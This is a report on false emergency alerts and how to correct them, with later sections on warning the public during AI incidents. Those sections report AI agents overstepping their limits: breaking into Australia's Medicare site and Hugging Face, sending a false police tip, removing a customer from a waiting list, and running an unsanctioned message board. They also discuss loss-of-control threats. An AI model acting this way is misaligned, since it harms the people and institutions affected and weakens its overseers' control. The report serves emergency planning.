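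5. Explain what happened.
6. Review the causes and fix them.

Agencies have usually stopped a false alert within minutes. Correcting it has taken much longer, mostly because nobody had prepared a correction.

### Hawaii, January 13, 2018

In 2017 Hawaii began preparing for a North Korean missile attack, and its emergency agency regularly ran drills without telling the officers on duty beforehand. In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, FCC attorney James Wiley (2018) described how one of these drills went wrong.

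The midnight shift supervisor decided to run a surprise drill during the 8 a.m. handover because staff would find it hard to respond well then. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the departing shift, so nobody was supervising the day officers.

At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned them, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it followed the script of a real alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

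Two of the three officers who heard the call understood that it was an exercise. The third, at the alert console, later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live missile alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for a test, and he clicked yes. At 8:07, phones, radios and televisions across the state warned of an incoming ballistic missile.

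The watch center found out a minute later, when the officer's own phone sounded the alarm. The correction took another 37 minutes.

| Time | What the agency was doing | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:08 | Nobody had noticed the mistake | 1 |
| 8:08 to 8:12 | Told the governor, Pacific Command and Honolulu police, then canceled the alert | 4 |
| 8:12 to 8:27 | Phoned counties and stations, and posted a denial on social media | 15 |
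| 8:27 to 8:31 | Chose a type of message and checked the choice with FEMA | 4 |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | Wrote and sent the correction | 14 |

The cancellation at 8:12 told phone companies and stations to stop repeating the alert. It didn't remove the warning from any phone or tell anyone that the alert was false.

The agency's drill checklist had no step for correcting a false alert, and staff had no correction template, according to FCC official Nicole McGinnis (2018) in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. Staff had to work out which official category fitted a message saying that nothing was happening. They called FEMA about this, and once someone answered, everyone agreed within 45 seconds, so the call wasn't the main cause of the delay.

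With a template, staff could have sent the correction at 8:12, when one employee was already using the software to cancel the alert. Hawaii had about 1.4 million residents and nearly 200,000 visitors that day. If all of them had received the alert and heard nothing more for the 38 minutes until 8:45, they would have spent a combined total of about a million hours in fear (1.6 million × 38 / 60). A correction at 8:12 would have reduced that to about 130,000. The true totals are lower because some phones never showed the alert and some people saw an early denial.

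Hawaii's emergency director, Major General Arthur Logan, put the warning time for a missile at about 15 minutes in testimony reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025). Anyone who believed the alert would therefore have expected an explosion by about 8:22. The agency first denied the threat publicly at 8:20, on Twitter, but the correction didn't reach people's phones until about 23 minutes after a missile would have landed.

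Wiley put the agency's Facebook denial at 8:20 too, but Pacific Command's timeline lists it at 8:23, which matches the 16-minute delay reported in the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). Governor David Ige retweeted the denial at 8:24. He said he couldn't do it sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password.

Chris Leonard, who ran five radio stations on Hawaii Island, heard the alert while driving to his studio and watched cars pull off the road ahead of him. The broadcast message falsely said that Pacific Command had detected a threat, which gave it the military's authority. Stations had no official correction to air until 8:45, but Leonard told senators that many had told their audiences well before then that the alert was false.

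Calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's phone lines, and many 911 calls didn't connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a summary from a public safety communications group. A state review found that key officials couldn't reach one another because the mobile networks were full. The agency's staff could use federal services that give emergency calls priority, but none reported doing so.

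On the day of the false alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said that there had been no missile and no hack, and blamed human error. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert, Top Administrator Resigns* (2018) reports that the state published its investigation seventeen days later and announced that it had fired the employee. The agency was right to explain promptly. The firing is harder to judge without the full personnel record, but firing someone for a mistake can discourage others from admitting theirs at once, which a fast withdrawal depends on.

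The FCC's final report concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the 38-minute delay. It also advised agencies to stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills.

### Ontario, Los Angeles County and the UAE

On January 12, 2020, a duty officer in Ontario, Canada, sent the whole province a false alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant. The Government of Ontario's investigation found that the officer had been testing the alert system at a shift change, thought they had switched to the training version, picked a nuclear template and sent it live at 7:23 a.m.

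The officer spotted the mistake immediately and phoned a supervisor within two minutes, but the correction took 108 minutes. Six supervisors exchanged calls, emails and texts about whether to "retract", "end" or "cancel" the alert, with no agreed meaning for these words. The agency's written policy was to send an end message in the same format as the original, even for an alert sent in error, but nobody mentioned it that morning.

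Pelmorex, the private company that runs Canada's alert system, told staff that the alert had expired and advised against sending another. It later argued that a second alarm would undermine trust in the system. This concern was reasonable, since a second alarm early on a Sunday would annoy many people, but the first had already frightened them, and Ontario's Cabinet Office noted at 8:24 that no other channel had the same reach. People also can't tell from an alert's expiry that the danger was never real.

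Approval took up most of the remaining time. The ministry's communications staff had a draft correction ready at 8:10, but senior officials insisted on approving the wording, and after they approved it, the minister's office asked for a small edit. The correction went out at 9:11. A brief, unrelated power loss at the plant that night had added to the confusion.

Trainees had brought up the Hawaii alert during the officers' training two months earlier, but they got no specific instructions on preventing or handling such a mistake. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had changed the system because of Hawaii. The officer who sent the later alert had about six weeks' experience and was working a seventh day in a row.

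On January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to nearly 10 million people. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the error to Genasys software, which failed to attach the map boundary and didn't warn staff that it was missing. Genasys suspected a network disruption, but engineers could not reproduce the fault.

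The county canceled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds. Garcia's office says the corrected message came 20 minutes later, while Rozdilsky and Baldasaro say in a commentary that it came 22 minutes after the alert. The two figures agree if Garcia's office counted from the cancellation.

Some phones kept receiving old warnings for days. Los Angeles County (2025) thought that phone masts had stored the messages and sent them when the power came back. Garcia's report, published a month later, rejects an earlier theory about downed masts and attributes the problem to overloaded networks, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. It is probably better informed, because his office had answers from FEMA and the FCC as well as the county. Under either explanation, a canceled alert can reappear, and the original wording was so vague that people outside the danger zone couldn't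 tell it wasn't meant for them. The county now puts the date and time in each message.

KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* notes that the county's independent report on its fire warnings left out the county-wide false alert. One official said the report covered only two other fires.

**United Arab Emirates, June 26, 2026.** The UAE's warning system sent residents false emergency alerts in the evening, which the national emergency authority blamed on a technical fault (Lacsina, 2026, *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*). The authority apologized and said it had found the problem shortly afterwards. It didn't explain the fault or give any times, so outsiders can't check the explanation or judge the speed of the response. Residents had good reason to take the alerts seriously, because the country's air defenses had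 recently been intercepting missiles and drones.

### How quickly officials corrected false alerts

The table adds the 2026 hijackings, whose causes differ from those of the accidents. Times run from the first false alert.

| Case | Cause | Minutes to first denial | Minutes to correction on the same channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2018 | Staff error | 13 | 38 |
| Ontario, 2020 | Staff error | 31 at most (Pelmorex's television channel), 43 (plant operator) | 108 |
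| Los Angeles County, 2025 | Software fault | 23 at most | 20 to 23 |
| UAE, 2026 | "Technical fault" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brazil, 2026 | Hijacking | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2026 | Hijacking | Under 15 | Unknown |
| Russia, 2026 | Hijacking | Unknown (ministry confirmed it on Monday) | Unknown |

Because of these gaps, we can't tell whether agencies are getting faster. Exact times are available for Hawaii and Ontario because governments investigated those alerts and published their findings. Any agency could do the same by recording when the false alert went out, when staff stopped it, when they first denied it and when they corrected it.

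Ukraine's Air Force, posting on its own Telegram channel, denied the false alerts about as quickly as Hawaii's agency denied its own.

McGinnis told senators that the FCC would advise agencies to correct false alerts over the systems that had carried them. This is harder after a hijacking, because the agency may have shut down its console or may not trust it. A state warning center could send the correction instead, if the county had arranged this beforehand. California's center can send phone alerts for every county in the state, and it did so for Los Angeles County from January 10 to January 30, 2025, while Genasys fixed its software.

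People who have just received a hijacked alert have reason to doubt the next message from the same source, so the correction should direct them to something they can check separately, such as the agency's website.

An intruder could also send a fake correction during a real attack, which could do more harm than a false warning by leading people to leave their shelters. The correction template therefore needs the same protection as the missile alert, including a second approver. In Hawaii, a second approver would have added little delay, since several officers were in the room and Pacific Command had confirmed by 8:10 that there was no missile.

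### What the accidents teach about design

**The test system should be separate from the live one.** Hawaii's officers used one screen and one login for both. The state's vendor later gave test and live alerts different colors, which helps, but an Ontario officer confused the training and live systems even though they had different colors and fonts and were labeled "training" and "live". Ontario staff could have both open at once with the same password, and the two systems shared identical templates. A separate login for the live system that also closes the training system would be much harder to miss than colors or labels. Wiley said that a separate domain or application for live alerts was already common practice in the industry.

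The confirmation screen should show the operator the alert's text, the area it covers and a rough count of the people about to receive it. "Are you sure?" is easy to click by reflex. Ontario's live system had an extra prompt and made the officer type a password again, but the alert still went out. Neither system showed the full message before sending it. Los Angeles County's software now warns staff when an alert will cover the whole county, which addresses the 2025 error.

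**Keep a correction ready to send.** Hawaii now has one. It doesn't have to be long. This invented example has 74 characters, so it would fit even the oldest phones:

"FALSE ALARM. No missile threat to Hawaii. The 8:07 am alert was a mistake."

The withdrawal message should give the time of the false alert so that people know which alert it withdraws, including anyone whose phone shows the old warning again later. After a suspected hijacking, the message should not state a cause until one is confirmed.

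Agencies should decide beforehand who can send a withdrawal. Senior officials can approve the wording months in advance, so that the officers on duty only have to confirm that the danger isn't real. Ontario's managers couldn't easily have stepped in, because only one of them had a login for the alert system.

In *Amendment of Part 11 of the Commission's Rules* (2018), the FCC allowed each authority to run up to two public tests a year using real alert codes. Organizers must tell the public beforehand and, where the equipment allows, label the message as a test. In another notice, the FCC pointed out that its rule on state alert plans didn't specify procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

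### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Officials often worry that people who have heard false alarms will ignore the next warning, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. The main studies disagree:

- The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, writing in 2009, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.
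- Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed the public in 2015 and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Yet people's own estimates of the false-alarm rate didn't match the real rate in their county.
- JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, published in 2019. The real false-alarm rate in a county didn't predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were actually more likely to say that they would act.
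- In a 2015 laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze, with a computer advising them. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Giving the probability of a freeze improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

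The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are hard evidence, but areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways their analysis didn't account for. The surveys rely on what people say they do, and people often describe themselves as more careful than they are. LeClerc and Joslyn controlled the false-alarm rate precisely, but their participants learned the outcome of each decision and had no home or family at risk.

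People also disagree about what a false alarm is. A family may call a warning false because the tornado missed their street, while forecasters count it as correct because the tornado hit the next town.

The casualty study deserves the most weight because it measures the harm that warnings are meant to prevent. Frequent false alarms probably weaken the response to tornado warnings somewhat. But that finding concerns false-alarm rates over years, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a single false missile alert. It also doesn't mean that agencies should warn less often, since the cost-loss rule already counts lost trust against issuing a warning.

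Research on Hawaii has looked mostly at emotions. In a 2020 study, the psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analyzed 1.2 million posts by 14,830 Twitter users from several weeks before and after the alert. Those who had shown the least anxiety beforehand took the longest to settle afterwards, nearly two days. A 2019 study from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes of the alert and the 38 minutes after the correction. During the alert, many people were trying to find out whether the warning was real. After the correction, many criticized the response and expressed distrust of the authorities. Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and neither study measured whether people obeyed a later warning.

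None of this research covers malicious alerts, and there may not yet be a study that does. The results might not carry over, because a tornado that never arrives makes people doubt the forecast, while a hijacked alert makes them doubt who sent it. They might then check the next alert before acting, which would protect them from fakes but delay them in a real emergency.

Some of the missing evidence already exists in company records. The developers of Ukraine's Air Alert could publish how many people deleted the app after November 1, 2026, and how many reinstalled it. American phone makers and carriers may be able to count how many customers turn off alerts after a false one. Both figures would be better than guesses, though neither would show what people do when a real warning arrives.

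### The test that people took for a catastrophe

An authentic, correctly labeled test can frighten people too. FEMA and the FCC announced in September 2026 that they would test EAS nationwide on November 17. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes how social media users interpreted the test as a sign of disaster.

The test came amid a series of outages and a reported threat of attack. Microsoft services had failed from November 12 to 14, and a contractor's work on a router had grounded flights across the country on November 13. Several large banks had problems the day before the test, and Apple had an outage on the day of the test. CNN had also just reported intelligence that Iran might be planning a radioactive or chemical attack on officials in Washington. Federal officials said they had found no evidence linking the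 disruptions.

TikTok videos predicted a 90-day blackout beginning on November 17 and told people to stock up on food, water and medicine. One widely shared video used altered footage of a November 9 news conference to make President Trump appear to announce the blackout. The account that posted it also promoted cryptocurrency. A real Defense Department program to let bases run for 90 days without the civilian power grid made the 90-day figure seem more credible.

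A rumor like this can start without a real test. In August, an X account claimed that a national alert had sounded in seven cities, according to Lead Stories' *PRANK Video Shows Woman Falling For A Fictional Alien Invasion Emergency Alert* (2026). The account's video showed a man pranking his mother in 2024 with a fictional alien invasion alert posted on YouTube in 2022.

FEMA answered the November rumors on Facebook. "We love a good fan theory as much as anyone," it wrote, "but there is no secret emergency happening here." It said it had scheduled the test in advance. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that Americans didn't need to stockpile supplies. Vice President JD Vance said that nobody needed to build a bunker and that officials saw no crisis coming, "but you have to be prepared for everything."

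FEMA's best argument was that the test had been announced in September, before the outages, so nobody could have timed it to match them. The joke probably did no harm, but a link to the dated notice would have persuaded more people who were already suspicious. Vance's message was less clear because people could easily quote the advice to prepare for everything without the reassurance before it.

Nobody knows how many people believed the rumors. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford against treating viral posts as evidence of a shift in public opinion, and said that the average conspiracy theory "dies on the vine". That seems right for this one, because it predicted a blackout on a particular day.

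If FEMA had suddenly called off the test until the outages and the Iran story had faded, people who already suspected a secret emergency would have taken it as confirmation. The test went ahead on the announced date, and no blackout occurred.

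## Warning the public during an AI incident

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have sent a mass alert about the actions of an AI system. The closest case is the text message that Daejeon sent because of AI-generated photographs, but it warned people about a wolf.

The term "AI incident" covers events that call for very different warnings.

People could use AI to spread false warnings during a real crisis. In a chemical leak like Toledo's, someone might use cloned voices to order the wrong neighborhood to leave. Residents would need to know which order is real, whether it covers their street and where to check. The message should start with the true instruction, so that someone who reads only half of it still ends up in the right place. Officials can explain later how the fakes were made.

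**An agent in a public system.** An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own, taking steps such as opening websites and running programs. If an agent enters a government system without permission, people who rely on that system would need to know whether it still works, whether the agent saw or changed their records, and whether they have to do anything.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, posted a notice about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. If an agent did the same to a hospital waiting list, the patient would need a phone call or a letter, not a citywide phone alert.

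If officials suspected a loss of control, in which a capable AI system keeps acting after its operators can no longer reliably stop or correct it, they would probably have to warn the public before they were sure. Telling people only that "an AI system has escaped" would not help them act. They would need to know which services might fail, what to do now, what officials don't yet know and when the next update will come.

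### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra, which was still June 18 in the United States, so accounts give both dates.

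| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI knew, the government didn't | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| Services Australia had OpenAI's email, the Prime Minister's office didn't know | September 10 to 19 | 9 |
| The Prime Minister's office knew, the public didn't | September 19 to 24 | 5 |

OpenAI found the break-in while searching billions of old agent runs. It began the search because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) posted a notice about the Hugging Face case, unaware that another OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

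OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The agency also has a 24-hour security center, so sending the email there might have saved most of that time. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a news site's summary of press reports, Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, 12 days after the email.

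OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. "We also should have handled our response better," it wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure in this case inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures work well for attacks by malicious hackers but don't suit "novel incidents of this kind". Staff weren't sure whether the incident was new or how new it was, so nobody considered its wider implications early.

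OpenAI's 29 days look less unusual beside Services Australia's own record. An audit reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of its 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it suggests that a new duty to report quickly will need to be enforced for government agencies as well as companies.

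In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unwanted behavior, and the tip fits one of them, submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

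It didn't name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Protecting those systems is a good reason to withhold a name until the weakness is fixed, but in the meantime people who use those websites can't find out whether the incident affects them. A more convincing tip could also have sent detectives after an innocent person.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing its own records. A week later, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases of unauthorized access, the earliest from April. Both companies learned of the break-ins by searching old records after a scandal, and the longest delays in these cases came before anyone at the companies knew. Emergency planners shouldn't assume that a company will call them within minutes of losing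 control of a system.

Companies have also been slow to decide which incidents they should disclose. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had been running their own message board on a German wiki. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behavior. It then wrote a voluntary framework and published its first six reports under that framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that OpenAI rated two of the newest "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

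### Who could issue a warning, and of what kind

Most published work on AI emergencies covers how officials detect and respond to them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how well the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a powerful system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals such a system, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) covers detection, escalation and containment. It recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and which signs should trigger a response. Without that agreement, officials would be arguing about definitions during the emergency, as Ontario's supervisors did over "retract", "end" and "cancel".

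Government plans have the same emphasis. CISA has a playbook for companies that choose to share information about AI security incidents with it. Australia's national crisis framework assigns responsibilities by type of hazard, including pandemics, natural disasters, terrorism and cyber incidents, according to ANAO, the country's audit office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) concluded that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, so the agencies that lead on each one need to reassess their plans.

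California has the most useful arrangement for public warnings, though perhaps unintentionally. SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The same office runs the state warning center, so it could send phone alerts itself. However, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so it wouldn't cover a case like the Medicare break-in. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

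An AI company isn't an alerting authority, so it can't send a phone alert even if it is certain of the danger. Officials who can send one must choose a category for it, and CAP, the data format for alerts, has none for AI. Its categories include fire, health, transport and infrastructure.

The required level of certainty is a bigger obstacle. The FCC's rules reserve imminent threat alerts on phones for dangers that are observed or likely (better than even odds). If officials thought there was a 20% chance that an AI system was out of control, they couldn't honestly send an imminent threat alert. Public safety messages are meant to accompany another alert, and only the President or the head of FEMA could issue a National Alert.

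During a suspected AI incident, officials can warn the public about the effects without knowing the cause. If an AI system may be interfering with a city's phone network, for example, officials can still observe that the network is failing. EAS already has event codes for 911 outages, hazardous materials, sheltering in place and general civil emergencies.

| Case | Likely to know first | Best official voice | Alert that fits |
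|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of fakes | Residents and emergency staff | The agency handling the real emergency | The same kind as the real warning |
| Agent in a public system | The AI company, or nobody | The agency that runs the system | None, unless a vital service fails |
| Suspected loss of control | The AI company | The national or state emergency agency | One for the effect, such as a 911 outage |

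### Which channels would still work

Officials may have to switch off a channel to contain an incident, as happened in Ukraine and Brazil in 2026. They could have to do the same if an AI agent were operating outside human control in a government network.

| Channel | Needs the internet? | Proof of the sender | Known failures | Value as a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone alerts by cell broadcast | The console does, the phone doesn't | In the US, IPAWS checks the authority, but phones check nothing | Hawaii 2018 (staff error), Brazil 2026 (hijacking) | Good while masts have power |
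| EAS through IPAWS | Usually | Stations check a signature if there is one | Hijacked station equipment since 2013 | Poor in an internet outage |
| EAS through the older relay | No | None | A false alert spread across several states in 2014 | Best when other networks fail |
| Alert apps | Yes | The operator's login | Ukraine and Russia, 2026 | Poor |
| Calls and texts to subscribers | The provider's servers do | Staff login | CodeRED, 2025 | Good if a second provider runs it |
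| Official social media | Yes | The platform's login | SEC 2024, Sacramento 2026 | For confirmation only |
| Agency website | Yes | The official web address | Slow updates | For confirmation only |

None of these channels both works without the internet and proves to the audience who sent the message. People whose internet is down would therefore have to compare two channels that depend on different equipment, such as a phone alert and a local radio station. A presenter at the station can call the county on a known number and tell listeners what the county said.

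### Warning early or waiting

The usual argument for waiting to warn the public is that an announcement about AI would cause panic. Disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare, but the Villanova hoax did cause a stampede.

The cost-loss rule from earlier helps here because it takes into account how much harm a warning would let people prevent. Suppose a false national alert costs each of 340 million Americans $2, or $680 million in total. If a true alert would prevent $100 billion of harm, sending one would be worthwhile even if the probability that the threat is real were only 0.7%. But if people could do nothing except worry, the alert would prevent no harm, and the rule wouldn't justify sending it even if officials were certain of the threat. Officials may still owe the public an explanation, which they can give at a press conference instead of through a phone alert.

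Telling the government is a separate decision from warning the public, and its threshold is much lower because a report takes very little effort and frightens nobody. By August 12 OpenAI knew the break-in had happened. It could have sent the government two sentences that day and the details later, and officials could have started checking the three other systems the agent had reached.

A better argument for keeping the public waiting a few days is that announcing a weakness in a government website invites others to exploit it. Services Australia was still confirming and fixing the weakness in mid-September, so part of the 14 days between OpenAI's email and the announcement was probably justified. The nine days it took to inform the Prime Minister's office weren't justified, since telling the office wouldn't have exposed the weakness.

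If companies must report every near miss, officials could get hundreds of minor reports and overlook the serious one. Reporting needs a threshold, and a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, suggests that companies shouldn't set it alone. Fortune (2026) describes reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out the shooting. They decided against it because the user's activity didn't meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat, and OpenAI banned the account instead. David Eby, the province's premier, has called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police.

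### Company or government as the voice

The company would know most about what its system was doing. PM&C says developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' behavior. Officials who spoke without the company's information could easily get the facts wrong.

But a company has reasons to play down its own accident. OpenAI regarded the wiki episode as similar to behavior it had already described publicly. That view may have been sincere, but outsiders couldn't judge it until Reuters reported the episode.

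Governments have their own interests in how an incident is disclosed. The tabled documents show that Australian staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in the end, in a speech at the United Nations. The government published the review's recommendations on November 10 but at first held back the rest of the review. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

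Albanese's first statement was careful all the same. He said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). That told people what they most wanted to know and left room for a correction. He hasn't needed one so far, and in November he told reporters that the agent had obtained no personal details.

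The government should give the warning, because it can issue alerts and tell people what to do, and the company should publish its own account of the facts soon afterwards. It is harder to slant the facts when two organizations with different interests each publish an account. Staff at the company also need a safe way to speak up if their managers won't. Australia's review recommends considering legal protections for people who report AI incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Australian government has promised an AI safety regulator with power to fine companies that don't notify it rapidly, with legislation planned for 2027.

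### Would people believe a true warning?

Experiments suggest that fakes make people doubt genuine material too:

- Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. It left people uncertain more often than it deceived them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.
- Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two experiments before the 2020 US election. Telling people about deepfakes didn't help them spot manipulated videos. It made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones.
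- Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested politicians who falsely dismissed true stories about scandals as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The excuse won back some support when the story was in writing but mostly failed against video.

All three used political material, and none asked people to act on an official warning. Phone alerts also look and sound different from videos in a feed, and most people have received far more genuine alerts than false ones. So doubts about videos may not carry over to alerts.

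More likely, people will spend longer looking for confirmation before they act, as many did in Hawaii. At the invented rate used earlier, 5% a minute, five extra minutes of checking would remove a quarter of a prompt warning's benefit. The experiment by Ternovski and colleagues is also evidence against public campaigns that only tell people to be suspicious of what they see. Telling them where to check would be more useful.

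An alert about AI also sounds like a hoax. Intruders have already used official channels to warn of zombies and an alien attack, and many people would take "an AI system is out of control" for another hoax. They would find "911 is not working" much easier to believe.

### What to prepare

Hawaii's 38 minutes show what happens when staff have to invent the wording. Each likely effect of an AI incident needs a draft, which officials can approve months ahead. This invented one has 208 characters, well under the limit of 360:

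"STATE EMERGENCY AGENCY 3:10 pm: Phone service is failing in this county. If you can't reach 911, go to the nearest fire station. Check local radio before acting on any call or text. Local radio will broadcast the next update at 4 pm."

The alert doesn't mention AI because adding "An AI system may be involved" would take 30 characters and wouldn't change what anyone should do. But if officials suspect AI, they should say so on the radio at 4 p.m., because people who learn later that the agency hid its suspicion may not trust the next alert.

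The company and the government also need a way to confirm each other's messages. A hoaxer could email a government in an AI company's name and announce a loss of control, and staff would have to decide whether to act without knowing if the message was real. As with a call about a gunman, the remedy is a list of known phone numbers that someone answers even at night. PM&C recommends that officials and AI companies exchange staff, which would also give each side someone to call.

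Exercises are the cheapest way to find the gaps. CISA ran the first federal exercise for an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. A useful exercise for public warning would start with a vague email from a company and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can send an alert. It should begin late on a Friday, because Services Australia read OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon and began validating it on Monday.
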